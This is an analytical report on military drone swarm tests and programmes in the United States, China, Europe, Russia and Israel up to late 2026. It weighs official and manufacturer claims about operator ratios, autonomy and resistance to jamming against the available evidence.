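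In February 2017 the school flew a swarm against one from the Georgia Institute of Technology. People sent only high-level commands, such as a message to engage, according to Georgia Tech, and software controlled the aircraft. The researchers wanted to see how two sets of autonomous tactics worked against each other. Altmann and Sauer worry about encounters between opposing swarms, and this was a harmless version of one. It did not test whether a swarm might mistake an innocent movement for an attack, because people had told both sides to fight.

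### Perdix and its "distributed brain"

In October 2016, three F/A-18 fighter jets released 103 Perdix drones over China Lake, a Navy test range in California. The drones had a wingspan of 30 cm and came out of dispensers that normally eject flares to confuse heat-seeking missiles. An F-16 had released 20 Perdix drones in Alaska in 2015, according to Air & Space Magazine's *Drones Swarm Like Gnats in Navy Video*.

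The Department of Defense announced in January 2017 that the drones had demonstrated "collective decision-making, adaptive formation flying, and self-healing". Collective decision-making meant that the operator gave the group a broad objective and the drones decided together how to carry it out, instead of each following a separately programmed flight. Computerworld's *US Department of Defence testing a swarm of autonomous, 3D printed drones* compares the operator to the coach of a sports team.

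Self-healing meant that the group adjusted when drones joined or left. William Roper, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for Perdix, said the swarm had no leader and every drone communicated with every other. If ten of 100 drones circling a point dropped out, for example, the other 90 could spread out to close the gaps. Closing gaps is easier than taking over a lost drone's work, which requires the others to know what it was doing and how much it had finished.

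The video of the test mostly shows formations. International Business Times' *Military Drones* lists four missions, three over targets and the last a circle 100 metres wide. Defense Daily's *DoD Office Launches Swarm Of 103 Micro UAVs* mentions a straight line, a horseshoe and a circle. Drones could fly these shapes by agreeing on which drone takes which position. The missions did not require them to identify the most important of several targets or finish a lost drone's search.

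The Pentagon's announcement did not give the number of operators, the number of drones that failed after release, or any measure of how well the rest closed the gaps. The evidence for self-healing is therefore mainly statements by officials promoting the programme. Keeping every drone in contact with every other, as Roper described, would be difficult in a larger swarm or under jamming, which the announcement does not mention. By contrast, the 100 quadcopters flown by Balázs and colleagues mostly needed to receive signals only from their neighbours.

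The evidence for the hardware is better. Perdix drones made from commercial parts survived ejection at Mach 0.6 and −10°C. This showed that a fighter could deliver a swarm far from its operators' base, partly overcoming the short range of small drones. The drones carried no weapons, and Roper stressed that people would always be "in the loop" in the networks the Pentagon envisioned.

### OFFSET and the goal of 250 vehicles

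DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a more ambitious programme, OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), from 2017 to 2021. It aimed to let a small infantry unit use 250 or more air and ground robots in a city, according to *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program* (Steinquest, 2021). DARPA paid Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman to build competing systems and tested both in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, on the Kentucky-Tennessee border.

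The test site was a mock town about 300 metres across, with some 45 buildings. Printed markers, similar to QR codes, represented bombs, enemy fighters, civilians and pieces of intelligence. Instead of using real weapons, the robots "attacked" by sending a Bluetooth signal to a device beside the marker, and some of those devices could disable a robot in the same way. The mission was to scout the town, isolate the main target, carry out a raid and seize important ground.

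Raytheon's team used up to 139 aerial and 44 ground vehicles, plus up to 100 simulated ones. A single commander directed them through a virtual-reality headset. The commander chose a tactic, such as inspecting the outside of a building, and could either pick the vehicles or leave that to a central program called the dispatcher, which looked for nearby vehicles with suitable equipment. The vehicles then planned their own routes, avoided obstacles and could swap places to continue the task when a drone's battery ran low. They regularly lost contact because their radios needed a clear line of sight to a base station.

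Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. They measured the commander's workload with wearable sensors and an algorithm that combined mental effort, speech, hearing, vision and physical activity. The algorithm estimated workload every five seconds, and the commander was overloaded in 3.2 per cent of 12,181 estimates, or about half an hour out of 17 hours.

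The measurement has weaknesses. Only two people served as commander, and both had helped to develop the system. The algorithm took visual workload from a model instead of measuring it, although the commander's main job was to look at a crowded virtual map. The researchers had trained the algorithm on a different task, supervising a simulated remotely piloted aircraft. The result is good evidence that an expert can supervise this many robots from an indoor command post, but much weaker evidence that an ordinary soldier could do so under fire.

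Northrop's team brought 274 vehicles: 158 quadcopters, 97 ground robots and 19 fixed-wing drones that could take off vertically. By the end of the event it was running 174 at once. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, the team's 2023 account, explains how one operator controlled them by drawing on a digital map with a mouse. In one run the operator deployed every available vehicle with nine commands and 14 sketched shapes or points. For example, given a single command to scan an area, the software split it into smaller regions and created a task for each.

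The robots then bid for the tasks in an auction run by central software. That software was a single point of failure, because the operator could not reach a robot that had lost contact with it, or command the swarm at all if the software crashed. At an earlier field test in the programme, Heron Systems, a smaller company, had demonstrated a decentralised auction in which robots out of contact with the command computer could still take on tasks through other robots. The largest test with Northrop's system nevertheless depended on a central computer.

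Northrop's swarm was much better at finding things than at acting on what it found. In one run with 100 vehicles, it detected 600 markers in about 20 minutes. But the ground robots could not determine their positions accurately enough to drive through doorways, so the team mostly took part in the scouting phase rather than the raid. Part of the difficulty was that the robots were cheap. Raytheon's vehicles cost between about $750 and $3,900 each, and only some of the more expensive ones had the sensors and computers needed indoors. This fits Bronk and Watling's complaint that people credit cheap drones with the abilities of expensive ones.

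The "one operator" also relied on other people. Northrop's operator worked with a commander who decided what the swarm should do, an engineer who monitored the robots, a field operations officer, eight or nine support staff and a network specialist. That is 13 or 14 people for 174 vehicles, or about 13 vehicles per person. Raytheon's team needed people to change batteries and watch for accidents. Another company showed a trailer that could launch, recover and charge up to 80 drones automatically, but it had only two landing pads and would have become congested in a mass launch.

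Neither team reached 250 physical vehicles at once. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) mentions more than 300, but that is the total for both teams' fleets, not the number controlled by one operator. DARPA gave no date for fielding the technology. The next step was an Army experiment in which a soldier, rather than an engineer, would command the swarm.

### Replicator and the purchase of cheap drones

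Replicator was mainly an attempt to buy drones quickly. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defence, announced it in August 2023 and promised to field thousands of cheap, expendable autonomous vehicles within 18 to 24 months. She presented it as an answer to China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops, and it became associated with the "hellscape" plan for the Taiwan Strait.

The Pentagon chose mostly existing products, including the Switchblade 600 loitering munition, as well as drone boats. It also paid companies to develop software that would let different makes of drone work together. By the deadline in August 2025, the programme had reportedly delivered hundreds of vehicles instead of thousands. The Pentagon then moved the work to a new organisation, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, under US Special Operations Command.

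The Drone Dominance Program, which began in 2025, took over the aim of buying drones in bulk and set a higher target. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*, reports that it aims to acquire more than 200,000 drones by 2027. Most are meant to be cheap one-way attack drones. Military operators test competing models in rounds called Gauntlets, and the Pentagon orders from the best performers. It ordered about 30,000 drones after the first round and planned to order about 60,000 more after the second, in the summer of 2026.

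Reliability seems to have improved quickly. In the first Gauntlet, only 24 per cent of drones managed to fly 10 km. In the second, all 11 models tested at long distance reached 15 km. But the published results cover how individual models perform, not whether the drones cooperate. A force with 200,000 of these drones could launch very large salvos, but the drones would not necessarily coordinate as a swarm.

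### The armed test at Camp Blanding

In January 2026, American troops at Camp Blanding in Florida launched four first-person-view drones, which a pilot normally flies through a camera feed. Three carried explosives and hit three inflatable tanks. The test was an early part of Swarm Forge, a Pentagon project that pairs elite military units with technology companies to test ways of fighting with and against AI. An official called the test the first "kinetic" drone swarm on American soil, meaning the first to use live weapons.

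The best-supported date for the test is 8 January. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026) gives that date for the test and for images from the Pentagon's video. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* (2026) gives 13 January, based on a press release that the drone-software company Auterion issued on 19 January. Material from the military's own record of the test is better evidence than a company's later announcement. The accounts almost certainly describe the same event, since the place, companies, single operator and three armed drones all match, and neither account mentions a second strike.

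According to Auterion, the operator assigned the objectives and authorised the use of weapons. The software then handled navigation, kept the drones in formation and out of each other's way, and guided them on the final approach. Because a person had selected the targets, the drones would count as semi-autonomous weapons under the American directive.

The drones cooperated to some extent. They were of three types but shared a communication system, and the fourth drone guided the other three as their "leader". They had to respond to one another to stay in formation and avoid collisions, and the explosions were nearly simultaneous. The group counts as a swarm under a broad definition, but not under that of Bates and Quick, who exclude groups that follow a leader.

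The test did not require the harder forms of cooperation. With three armed drones and three assigned targets, there was nothing to divide up. No armed drone was lost on the way, so none had to take over another's target. Three drones that did not communicate could also have struck at nearly the same moment if someone had timed their flights in advance. Disabling one drone in flight would have been a more revealing test of whether another would switch to the most important target. Disabling the leader would have shown whether the other three could finish the attack without it.

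The official did not tell DefenseScoop whether the drones used AI, or how. Neither account mentions jamming, and the targets were inflatable tanks that could not return fire. Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, said that "the one-pilot, one-drone model is obsolete". The test supports his claim for the work of three pilots, but his company sells the alternative, and a demonstration on a friendly range is weak evidence of how often such an attack would succeed in a war.

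### Large unarmed swarms and small armed ones

The number of vehicles rose in most of the unarmed tests and then fell sharply when the drones carried explosives.

| Test | Most physical vehicles at once | How the group divided its work | Explosives |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOCUST, 2015 | 9 | Drones kept formation, with no reported division of tasks | None reported |
| Naval Postgraduate School, 2015 | 50 | Operators formed the groups, and drones identified their leaders | None |
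| Perdix, 2016 | 103 | By collective decision, according to the Pentagon | None |
| OFFSET, Raytheon team, 2021 | Up to 183 | The commander or a central program chose vehicles for each task | None |
| OFFSET, Northrop team, 2021 | 174 | Robots bid for tasks, and a central program awarded them | None |
| Camp Blanding, 2026 | 4 | The operator assigned the targets | On three drones |

This does not mean that the coordination software got worse. Armed tests destroy the drones, require explosives specialists and make navigation errors more dangerous. Nathan Ecelbarger, whose US National Drone Association helped to run the Florida test, complained that "restrictions and red tape" prevented such tests at many American bases. Inside Unmanned Systems notes that Auterion's software had already controlled 20 drones during an Army exercise in Hawaii. In December 2025 the company had combined ten drones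 from three manufacturers in a demonstration in Munich. Meier says that the software can handle hundreds of drones, but he is describing its design, not a test result.

The large and small tests therefore support different conclusions. OFFSET is good evidence that one trained operator, with helpers, can direct well over 100 vehicles. Camp Blanding is evidence that one operator can carry out a coordinated strike with live warheads. Neither shows that 100 armed drones could divide up targets and keep attacking after some are lost, because each test leaves out something that makes such an attack difficult. Sceptics such as King can fairly cite that gap. But if Johnson is right about perceptions, a rival's belief that the United States will soon combine the two abilities could matter before any test confirms it.

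### The programmes of late 2026

The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator is the latest American attempt to let one person direct a fleet of uncrewed vehicles. The software programme is meant to cover vehicles from different manufacturers and in more than one domain, such as air and sea. The Pentagon opened a competition for companies in January 2026 and announced on 19 November that the programme had advanced. According to the announcement, carried in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), software was evaluated on whether it works with any vehicle and lets operators assign tasks, manage the fleet and understand what it is doing.

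The Pentagon did not say how many vehicles were involved or which decisions they made themselves. It plans to publish the results when the competition ends. The word "orchestrator" suggests a central program that assigns tasks, as in OFFSET, though the vehicles might still coordinate the details with each other. The results will be most informative if they include what happened when vehicles lost contact with the operator.

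Around the same time, the US Army held a live-fire demonstration in Germany to evaluate options for its future units. Singsit (2026), in *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany*, reported on 16 November that it involved coordinated drone strikes, uncrewed ground vehicles and existing missile systems. Using drones together with missiles fits King's view that swarms will depend on other weapons. The phrase "coordinated drone strikes" is ambiguous because either the drones or their operators could have coordinated the strikes.

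The Pentagon is also changing who controls its drone programmes. On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces. It will have a four-star commander and "service-like authorities", which would give it some of the powers of a branch such as the Army or Navy. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth wanted to combine buying drones with using them, so that troops and engineers could adapt them quickly. The services are also introducing career paths for specialists in autonomous warfare.

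A team called Project Agincourt, named after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen defeated a larger French army, has a year to prepare the command. Owen West, who took leave from his post as director of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, leads the team with Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. In a memo dated 30 November, they set 1 October 2027 as the date for initial operational capability, when the command can begin limited operations.

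The command still lacks some of the legal authority it needs. A new unified combatant command requires legislation, and Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports a deadline of 31 December for discussing the command's powers with Congress. The Pentagon is to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. If Congress does not act, Hegseth could delegate powers he already has under the memo's plan.

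The command could bring together work divided among Replicator, Drone Dominance, Swarm Forge and the Orchestrator programme. Its approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of cheap uncrewed forces, adapt them rapidly and make the enemy spend more than the United States does. An armed force could do all this with salvos, so the command's creation is stronger evidence of American commitment to drones in general than to swarms.

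## Chinese tests and what can be verified about them

China's state-owned companies have announced flights of up to 200 drones at once, slightly more vehicles than in the largest American tests. They have also described harder kinds of cooperation than formation flying, including drones that swap roles and keep working under jamming. But nearly all the evidence comes from the manufacturers or state television.

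### Record flights and a truck-mounted launcher

China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned maker of military electronics, was responsible for the best-known early flights. Mönch's *Swarm Intelligence Key to Future Development* reports that CETC set a record at the Zhuhai air show in November 2016 with 67 fixed-wing drones, beating the US Navy's 50. The Pentagon had already flown 103 Perdix drones in October, but did not announce this until January 2017. The Chinese flight may not have taken place at the show. According to Popular Science's *China is making 1,000-UAV drone swarms now*, CETC and Tsinghua University released a video there that combined footage of unarmed drones with a computer-generated sequence in which drones hunted down and destroyed a missile launcher in a city.

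In June 2017 CETC announced a flight of 119 drones, but Popular Science gives the number as 117. The difference hardly matters militarily, but outsiders cannot settle even the number of drones without independent records of the flight. China Daily's *China launches record-breaking drone swarm* (2017) mentions catapult launches and formations, but no division of tasks. *Drone swarms vs conventional arms* (Feng, 2017) describes huge rubber bands launching the drones one at a time over "unidentified mountains". Later that year, a CETC research institute flew 200 drones.

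In September 2020 the institute tested a system closer to a weapon, a truck carrying 48 launch tubes. Helicopters also released at least two drones. In *China Conducts Test Of Massive Suicide Drone Swarm Launched From A Box*, TWZ counted no more than 11 drones flying in formation in the footage, while a person directed them from a tablet. Tate (2020), writing for the defence publisher Janes, likewise described a "small swarm" and a simulated attack on a mock target. Tangermann, in *Brutal Chinese Weapon Launches Swarm of Explosive Suicide Drones*, reported that 48 armed drones were launched, but this seems to confuse the number of tubes with the number of drones. Tangermann also reported that troops picked the targets on the tablet. If so, the drones were semi-autonomous weapons under the American definition.

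Chinese sources disagreed about how close the system was to entering service. Tate cites a Chinese magazine, *Ordnance Technology*, which expected the truck to join the armed forces soon. The South China Morning Post's *China tests swarm of ‘suicide drones’ launched from a truck and helicopters* cites a military insider who said that the drones were still in early development, that the armed forces had not worked out how to protect the communications from jamming, and that the AI was too slow to react.

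### The claim that one soldier can control 200 drones

On 20 January 2026 the state broadcaster, China Central Television (CCTV), showed a test by the National University of Defence Technology, part of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026) reports CCTV's claim that one person can control more than 200 fixed-wing drones launched at the same time from several vehicles. Each drone could reportedly switch between scouting, distracting the enemy and attacking.

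Xiang Xiaojia, a researcher at the university, told CCTV that the drones cooperate through "interconnection and autonomous negotiation". This could mean something like the auctions in which drones bid for tasks. Xiang also said that the team had tested an anti-jamming algorithm under electromagnetic interference, and that drones using it could still plan their own routes and search an area together.

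These would be more important abilities than flying in formation, but few details have been published. The figure of 200 is how many drones one person can supposedly control, not how many flew in the test. Viewers saw researchers monitoring several drones on a screen, but could not tell from this how many people the operator relied on. In the American OFFSET programme, one team's "single operator" had about a dozen helpers. Xiang also did not specify how strong the interference was, which signals it blocked or how much it impaired the drones' search.

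Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), writing for the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, put more weight on training than on this test. They find it most noteworthy that the PLA has made drone warfare part of its annual training requirements instead of leaving it to one-off exercises. On 4 January, for example, CCTV showed a navy unit defending itself against several waves of attack drones flying very low. Regular training is better evidence of commitment than a televised demonstration, but the waves CCTV showed could also have come from a salvo.

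### The Atlas demonstration

On 25 March 2026 CCTV broadcast what it called the first full demonstration of Atlas, a CETC system made up of a launch vehicle named Swarm-2, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. CCTV's *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026) gives this sequence:

1. A test range held three similar-looking targets, one of them representing an enemy command vehicle.
2. Atlas scouted the targets and identified the command vehicle "autonomously".
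3. Swarm-2 opened its launcher and released one drone every three seconds to keep them safely apart.
4. The drones locked on to the command vehicle in flight, and the footage shows a drone hitting it.

CCTV also reported that Swarm-2 can carry 48 drones and that one operator can control up to 96, or two full launchers. EurAsian Times' *96 Drones, One Operator* (2026) gives 96 as the limit for one command vehicle. These figures are capacities, and CCTV did not report how many drones flew. Launching 48 at three-second intervals would take 2 minutes and 21 seconds. CCTV's clip for foreign audiences lasts 79 seconds, so it could show at most 27 launches at that rate. It ends with an animation of a swarm.

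The launcher is still the most convincing part of the demonstration. The US Naval Postgraduate School needed more than 28 minutes to launch 50 drones in 2015, and a vehicle that can launch almost as many in under three minutes would remove much of that delay. The drones in the January test came from a launcher named Swarm I, which sounds like an earlier version of Swarm-2. Atlas may therefore build on the university's system, and the two demonstrations may not be independent evidence.

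It is less clear how Atlas identified the target. CCTV reported that this happened before the launcher opened, but EurAsian Times reported that it happened after the launch. The drones may have found the command vehicle themselves, or another sensor may have found it first, in which case they may only have had to fly to a known location and home in on a familiar image. Neither account makes clear whether a person approved the choice of target. A CETC engineer, Zhang Wei, told viewers that the swarm had identified the vehicle and that "next, we will carry out an autonomous strike", so an operator could have given permission in between.

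A single correct choice among three targets is also weak evidence of good recognition, because a blind guess would be right a third of the time. The chance of guessing correctly five times in a row is only 1 in 243, so a series of trials would be much more informative, especially if someone outside the project arranged the targets.

Army Recognition's *China’s New Atlas Drone Swarm System Demonstrates How Algorithm-Driven Warfare Becomes Operational* (2026) reasonably argues that seeing scouting, launch and attack in one sequence is more informative than seeing a vehicle parked at an exhibition. But it treats the steady launch intervals as a sign of "operational maturity". The intervals show that a launcher worked on a test range, but they do not show that troops could use the system against an enemy trying to destroy it.

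### What footage can establish

Early Chinese announcements usually gave the number of drones that flew, whereas those of 2026 emphasise how many the system could control.

| Test | Drones reported or seen flying together | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| CETC, 2016 | 67 | Not given |
| CETC, June 2017 | 119 (117 in Popular Science) | Not given |
| CETC, later in 2017 | 200 | Not given |
| CETC truck, 2020 | Up to 11 | 48 launch tubes |
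| National University of Defence Technology, January 2026 | No total given | More than 200 per operator |
| Atlas, March 2026 | No total given | 48 per launcher, 96 per operator |

The number of drones is easier to verify when they fly in public. Janes' *Special Report* (2026) describes ten Yunying-25 surveillance drones flying together in the city of Yibin during CCTV's Spring Festival Gala in February 2026. Their manufacturer, the state-owned Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), has also shown ten of them cooperating in an emergency, but that scene was computer-generated.

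Even genuine, uncut footage of a formation cannot show how the drones coordinate. They may be following routes programmed before take-off, receiving commands from a computer on the ground or exchanging messages with nearby drones, and all three can look the same. If a drone crashed on camera and another took over its target, analysts would still need a record of the radio traffic to know whether the drones had reassigned the target themselves.

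Jamming cannot be seen in video footage, so to judge a claim that drones resisted it, analysts need to know the jammer's power, its distance from the drones and the frequencies it covered. They also need to know whether it blocked the operator's link, satellite navigation or the messages between drones, because losing one of these may affect a drone much less than losing another.

The boldest claim is that the drones can complete the mission together "even with zero signal". *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (Hosford, 2026), an analysis for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, quotes CETC engineers as saying this on state television. "Zero signal" could mean only that the drones have lost contact with the operator, in which case they could still coordinate by radio. If they have also lost contact with each other, they must either track their neighbours with sensors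 or follow a plan made earlier, which would make them behave like a salvo.

A viewer could not tell from a successful strike which of these had happened, or whether the link had been cut at all. Hosford thinks similar claims in China's civilian drone industry make CETC's claim somewhat more credible. One small company, Xuzhou Shuotai Technology, advertises a vision module that lets an attack drone recognise targets by itself. Such products make it plausible that a drone could finish an attack without its operator, but they provide little evidence about whether it could reassign targets with its neighbours. The advertisements are also manufacturers' claims, so they cannot confirm CETC's.

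### CETC's own assessment

In September 2026, CETC's research institute warned that hundreds of drones flying together are impressive to watch but do not prove that a swarm would be effective in combat, according to *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. According to the article, China has mastered route planning and task allocation for large swarms of fixed-wing drones, and swarms of a single drone type can recover on their own from losses, broken communications and interference.

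The institute lists many unsolved problems. Mixed groups of air, land and sea vehicles do not yet cope well when an enemy disrupts their communications, and drones struggle to pick out small targets against a cluttered background. Researchers are still working on how a swarm should adapt its tactics to an opponent. The institute also complains that the industry duplicates projects and pays too much attention to hype. It wants more realistic drills and further breakthroughs in resistance to jamming.

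A manufacturer's admission of weaknesses in its technology is more persuasive than its praise, though CETC may also be arguing for more research funding. Its caution about mixed swarms is hard to reconcile with CCTV's description of Atlas, in which drones of different sizes complement each other. Swarms of a single type reportedly recover from jamming already, but CETC has not explained how strong that jamming was or why resistance to it still needs a breakthrough.

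### The Jiu Tian and the displays of late 2026

The Jiu Tian, AVIC's uncrewed mothership for smaller drones, first flew on 11 December 2025 in Shaanxi province, according to TWZ's *China’s High-Flying Swarm Mothership Drone Has Flown* (2025). AVIC says it has a 25-metre wingspan, can carry 6 tonnes, can fly up to 7,000 km without a payload and can stay in the air for up to 12 hours. It could therefore carry small drones far beyond their own range.

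The Jiu Tian's first flight began its flight testing but did not demonstrate its use as a swarm carrier. AVIC has confirmed that a module shown at the 2024 Zhuhai air show is meant to launch swarms, and state television has shown such a launch in a computer rendering. A demonstration would require the small drones to leave the aircraft safely, find each other and start working as a group.

Chinese organisations have continued to publicise swarms since September 2026. On 4 October CCTV showed an army brigade practising against a "dense swarm" with lasers, microwaves, interceptor drones and guns (Feng, 2026, *China's state television airs rare footage of PLA anti-drone laser, microwave equipment*). The exercise indicates that the PLA expects to face massed drones, but not whether the attacking drones cooperated. In November a Chinese team set a record for numbers with 116 underwater drones,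 which Hively (2026), in *A Chinese team made a big splash with a drone swarm*, regards as more than a gimmick. Like the early flights over land, the record does not establish how well the vehicles could divide up a military task.

The December air show in Zhuhai was also due to feature an upgraded version of Hongshan, software for managing different kinds of uncrewed vehicles. Liang (2026) reports in *Upgraded China-made autonomous mission management system to debut at Airshow China 2026* that the software's developer planned to send commands from Zhuhai to a base in Inner Mongolia, about 2,600 km away. Success would show that the vehicles can receive orders over that distance while the satellite link works, but not what they do when an enemy cuts the link.

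At the show, companies exhibited small attack drones and two larger models, the CS-200 and CS-500, which resemble the Iranian-designed Shahed drones that Russia fires at Ukraine. AsiaOne's *China displays swarm and strike drones at air show* (2026) says these larger drones can attack in autonomous swarms. It also cites a plan to build 10,000 a year, with a possible maximum of 100,000. Production on that scale would allow very large salvos even if the swarming software worked poorly.

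Some of the systems on display were still prototypes, but a foreign defence executive told reporters that "at a certain point military rivals have to assume it's real, and dangerous". This is the reaction Johnson's argument about perceptions predicts.

### What Chinese military writers want swarms to do

On 17 March 2026 the PLA's official newspaper, *PLA Daily*, published "On 'Winning by Quantity' in 'Swarm Operations'". According to *Achieving Victory Through Quantity* (McCauley, 2026), an English summary for the US Army War College, the article advocates replacing some expensive precision weapons with large numbers of cheap drones. It stresses that this would work only if China could keep costs down, produce drones in bulk and keep supplying them to units.

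The argument is based on Lanchester's square law, a formula from the First World War. Under this law, a force's strength equals the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. If 300 cheap drones fight 100 expensive ones, each expensive drone must be nine times as effective for the sides to be equal, because the larger force has three times as many drones shooting and three times as many to be shot down.

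The formula assumes that every unit can keep firing at any opponent until the unit itself is destroyed. A one-way attack drone can strike only once, so tripling the number of drones at most triples the number of targets they can destroy. The advantage shrinks further if several drones choose the same target, so the writers' case for quantity also depends on networks that let drones divide up the targets. Jamming or a microwave weapon could disable many drones at once, so a larger swarm might only lose more of them.

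After the Atlas demonstration, the Chinese military commentator Wang Yunfei described three specific uses for the drones, according to EurAsian Times. They could overwhelm air defences by arriving in waves from several directions, circle over a target until they had a good chance to strike, or fly low to attack targets deep inside enemy territory. Salvos could do much of this, but being able to hit air defences or distant bases successfully at the start of a war would strengthen the incentive to strike first. Wang's remarks are a commentator's view of what Atlas makes possible and do not describe the PLA's war plans.

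*PLA Daily* says one advantage of drones is that they do not tire or lose their nerve. It also says people should still make strategic judgements, set objectives and respond to sudden developments. McCauley notes that other PLA writers also stress the human role, and that this raises questions about how much autonomy the armed forces will allow.

A swarm could still choose its own targets even if people stayed in charge of strategy. Requiring people to respond to sudden developments is stricter, because a commander might need to call off an attack already under way. That would require a working radio link, and a swarm designed to continue without one might be impossible to stop.

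## Tests by Russia, Europe, India and others, and use in war

Most of the swarms that European armed forces have recently shown had ten drones or fewer. India has flown larger ones. Israel used small groups of drones in combat in Gaza in 2021, and some Ukrainian units attack with three drones that divide the work among themselves. Russia sometimes launches hundreds of drones in one night, but most of them fly separate routes without responding to each other.

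### Dividing a search and pooling the results

In the British Army's Warfighting Experiment 2026, British, American and Australian soldiers spent three weeks testing drone swarms on Salisbury Plain. According to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026), the drones flew to an area, software split it up, and the drones scanned it and sent back images. Operators launched up to six drones at a time, compared with two in earlier exercises. Almost constant rain and targets hidden in woodland made conditions harder than on many test ranges. Neither the Australian nor the British account mentions a drone dropping out, so they don't show whether the others would have covered its part of the search.

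The British Army considers the exchange of data between the three countries the main achievement. Information collected by a British swarm went to a British server, which passed it straight on to American and Australian servers, so an Australian commander could see almost immediately what British drones had found. But the three countries took turns flying, so drones from different countries did not have to coordinate in the air. An enemy could also stop the exchange by cutting the links to the servers. Next year's experiment will add simulated drones to real ones to reach the numbers an army might use in a war.

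On 28 April 2026 eight quadcopters flew near Usk in south-east Wales to show the Ministry of Defence how one person might supervise many drones. Janes' *Applied Intuition UK progresses UAV swarming effort to boost British combat mass* (2026) reports that each drone had its own pilot as a safety measure, so the flight did not show how many pilots the software could replace. In the scenario, larger fixed-wing drones would pass information to the quadcopters, but the larger drones did not fly. A manager at Applied Intuition UK, the company leading the project, said there should be no limit to the size of a swarm, which a flight of eight drones cannot test.

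Sweden announced a surveillance swarm in January 2025. Gosselin-Malo (2025), in *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops*, describes a video of ten quadcopters taking off and sending back pictures from above snowy forests. Saab, the aerospace company that helped design the control software, said one operator could assign tasks to one or more swarms from a mobile phone. The video is evidence that the drones can fly together and send pictures, but the claim about the single operator is Saab's own.

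Singsit (2026), in *Leonardo and Baykar complete first K-SWARM live flight tests in Türkiye*, reports that the Italian company Leonardo and the Turkish company Baykar finished the first phase of flights in June 2026, and that their programme aims to improve coordination between crewed and uncrewed aircraft. Despite the programme's name, such a team need not be a swarm, because each drone could take orders from the crewed aircraft without coordinating with the other drones.

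India has displayed much larger groups. At the Army Day parade in Delhi in January 2021, the Indian Army flew 75 drones in simulated attacks on targets such as tanks and fuel dumps. In August 2022 it announced that its mechanised forces were receiving swarm drones. But a parade can be rehearsed and involves no enemy jamming, unlike the fighting in May 2025, when India and Pakistan both used drones.

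### Russian announcements and captured drones

The Russian manufacturer Kronshtadt has promoted swarms since 2021. It planned a large combat drone, the Grom, that would direct up to ten small ones. The small drones would exchange data, reassign tasks in flight and replace a lost leader. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds no verifiable evidence that Russia has fielded such a swarm.

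In 2023 Kronshtadt announced that it would develop swarm-control software with another drone manufacturer, which CSIS takes as a sign that Kronshtadt's own efforts had failed. A year later the company was showing only a revised airframe. Ukrainian soldiers who spoke to CSIS could not confirm that Russia had used such a swarm. Russia often sends experimental weapons into combat, so the lack of confirmed use is fairly strong evidence that the swarm never got beyond a concept.

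The V2U, the Russian attack drone that can reportedly select its own targets, is a more serious candidate because Ukrainians have recovered and examined several. According to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025), the drone's first known combat use was in February 2025. It carries a 2.9 kg warhead. Russia has reportedly sent V2Us out in groups of two to about six.

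The best evidence that V2Us cooperate is an attack in May 2025 on Velykyi Burluk, a village in the Kharkiv region. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist who inspects captured drones, reported that seven V2Us formed a circle before diving at their targets. The drones' wings were painted different colours, which he believes helped them recognise each other and stay in formation. Much like the five research drones that followed each other by lidar, drones that track each other by camera have no radio link for an enemy to jam.

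Beskrestnov inferred how the drones worked from how they flew, but flying in a circle does not show that they divided up the targets. Ukraine's military intelligence directorate published details of the V2U but did not address whether it can swarm. The targets appear to have been vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market. If the drones chose them, either the software could not reliably distinguish civilians from soldiers or someone had programmed it to treat civilian vehicles as legitimate targets.

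CSIS and Long War Journal disagree about whether an operator can control a V2U. CSIS reports that intercepted drones lacked the necessary communication parts, whereas Long War Journal describes a mobile-internet router, with a Ukrainian SIM card, that allows manual control. Russia has changed the design over time, so both may be right about different versions. Militarnyi's *Russian V2U Drone Equipped with Chinese Mesh Modem to Increase Efficiency* (2026) shows a modem that Beskrestnov photographed on a V2U in February 2026. Such modems let an operator control drones in real time, so newer V2Us may depend more on people than older ones did.

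### Israel in Gaza, May 2021

Israel's 11-day campaign in Gaza is often described as the first use of a drone swarm in combat. For example, *Israel used swarm of drones to attack Hamas terrorists* (De Lea, 2021) cites a New Scientist report that it may have been the first.

The most direct account comes from the commander of the paratroop company involved, a major known publicly only by the initial "Mem". A Times of Israel article, reprinted by UAS Vision, quotes him as saying that the company flew more than 30 sorties with swarms, which gathered intelligence and helped other drones to attack. By this account, each quadcopter watched a particular patch of southern Gaza, and when one detected a rocket or mortar launch, armed aircraft or ground units attacked the site.

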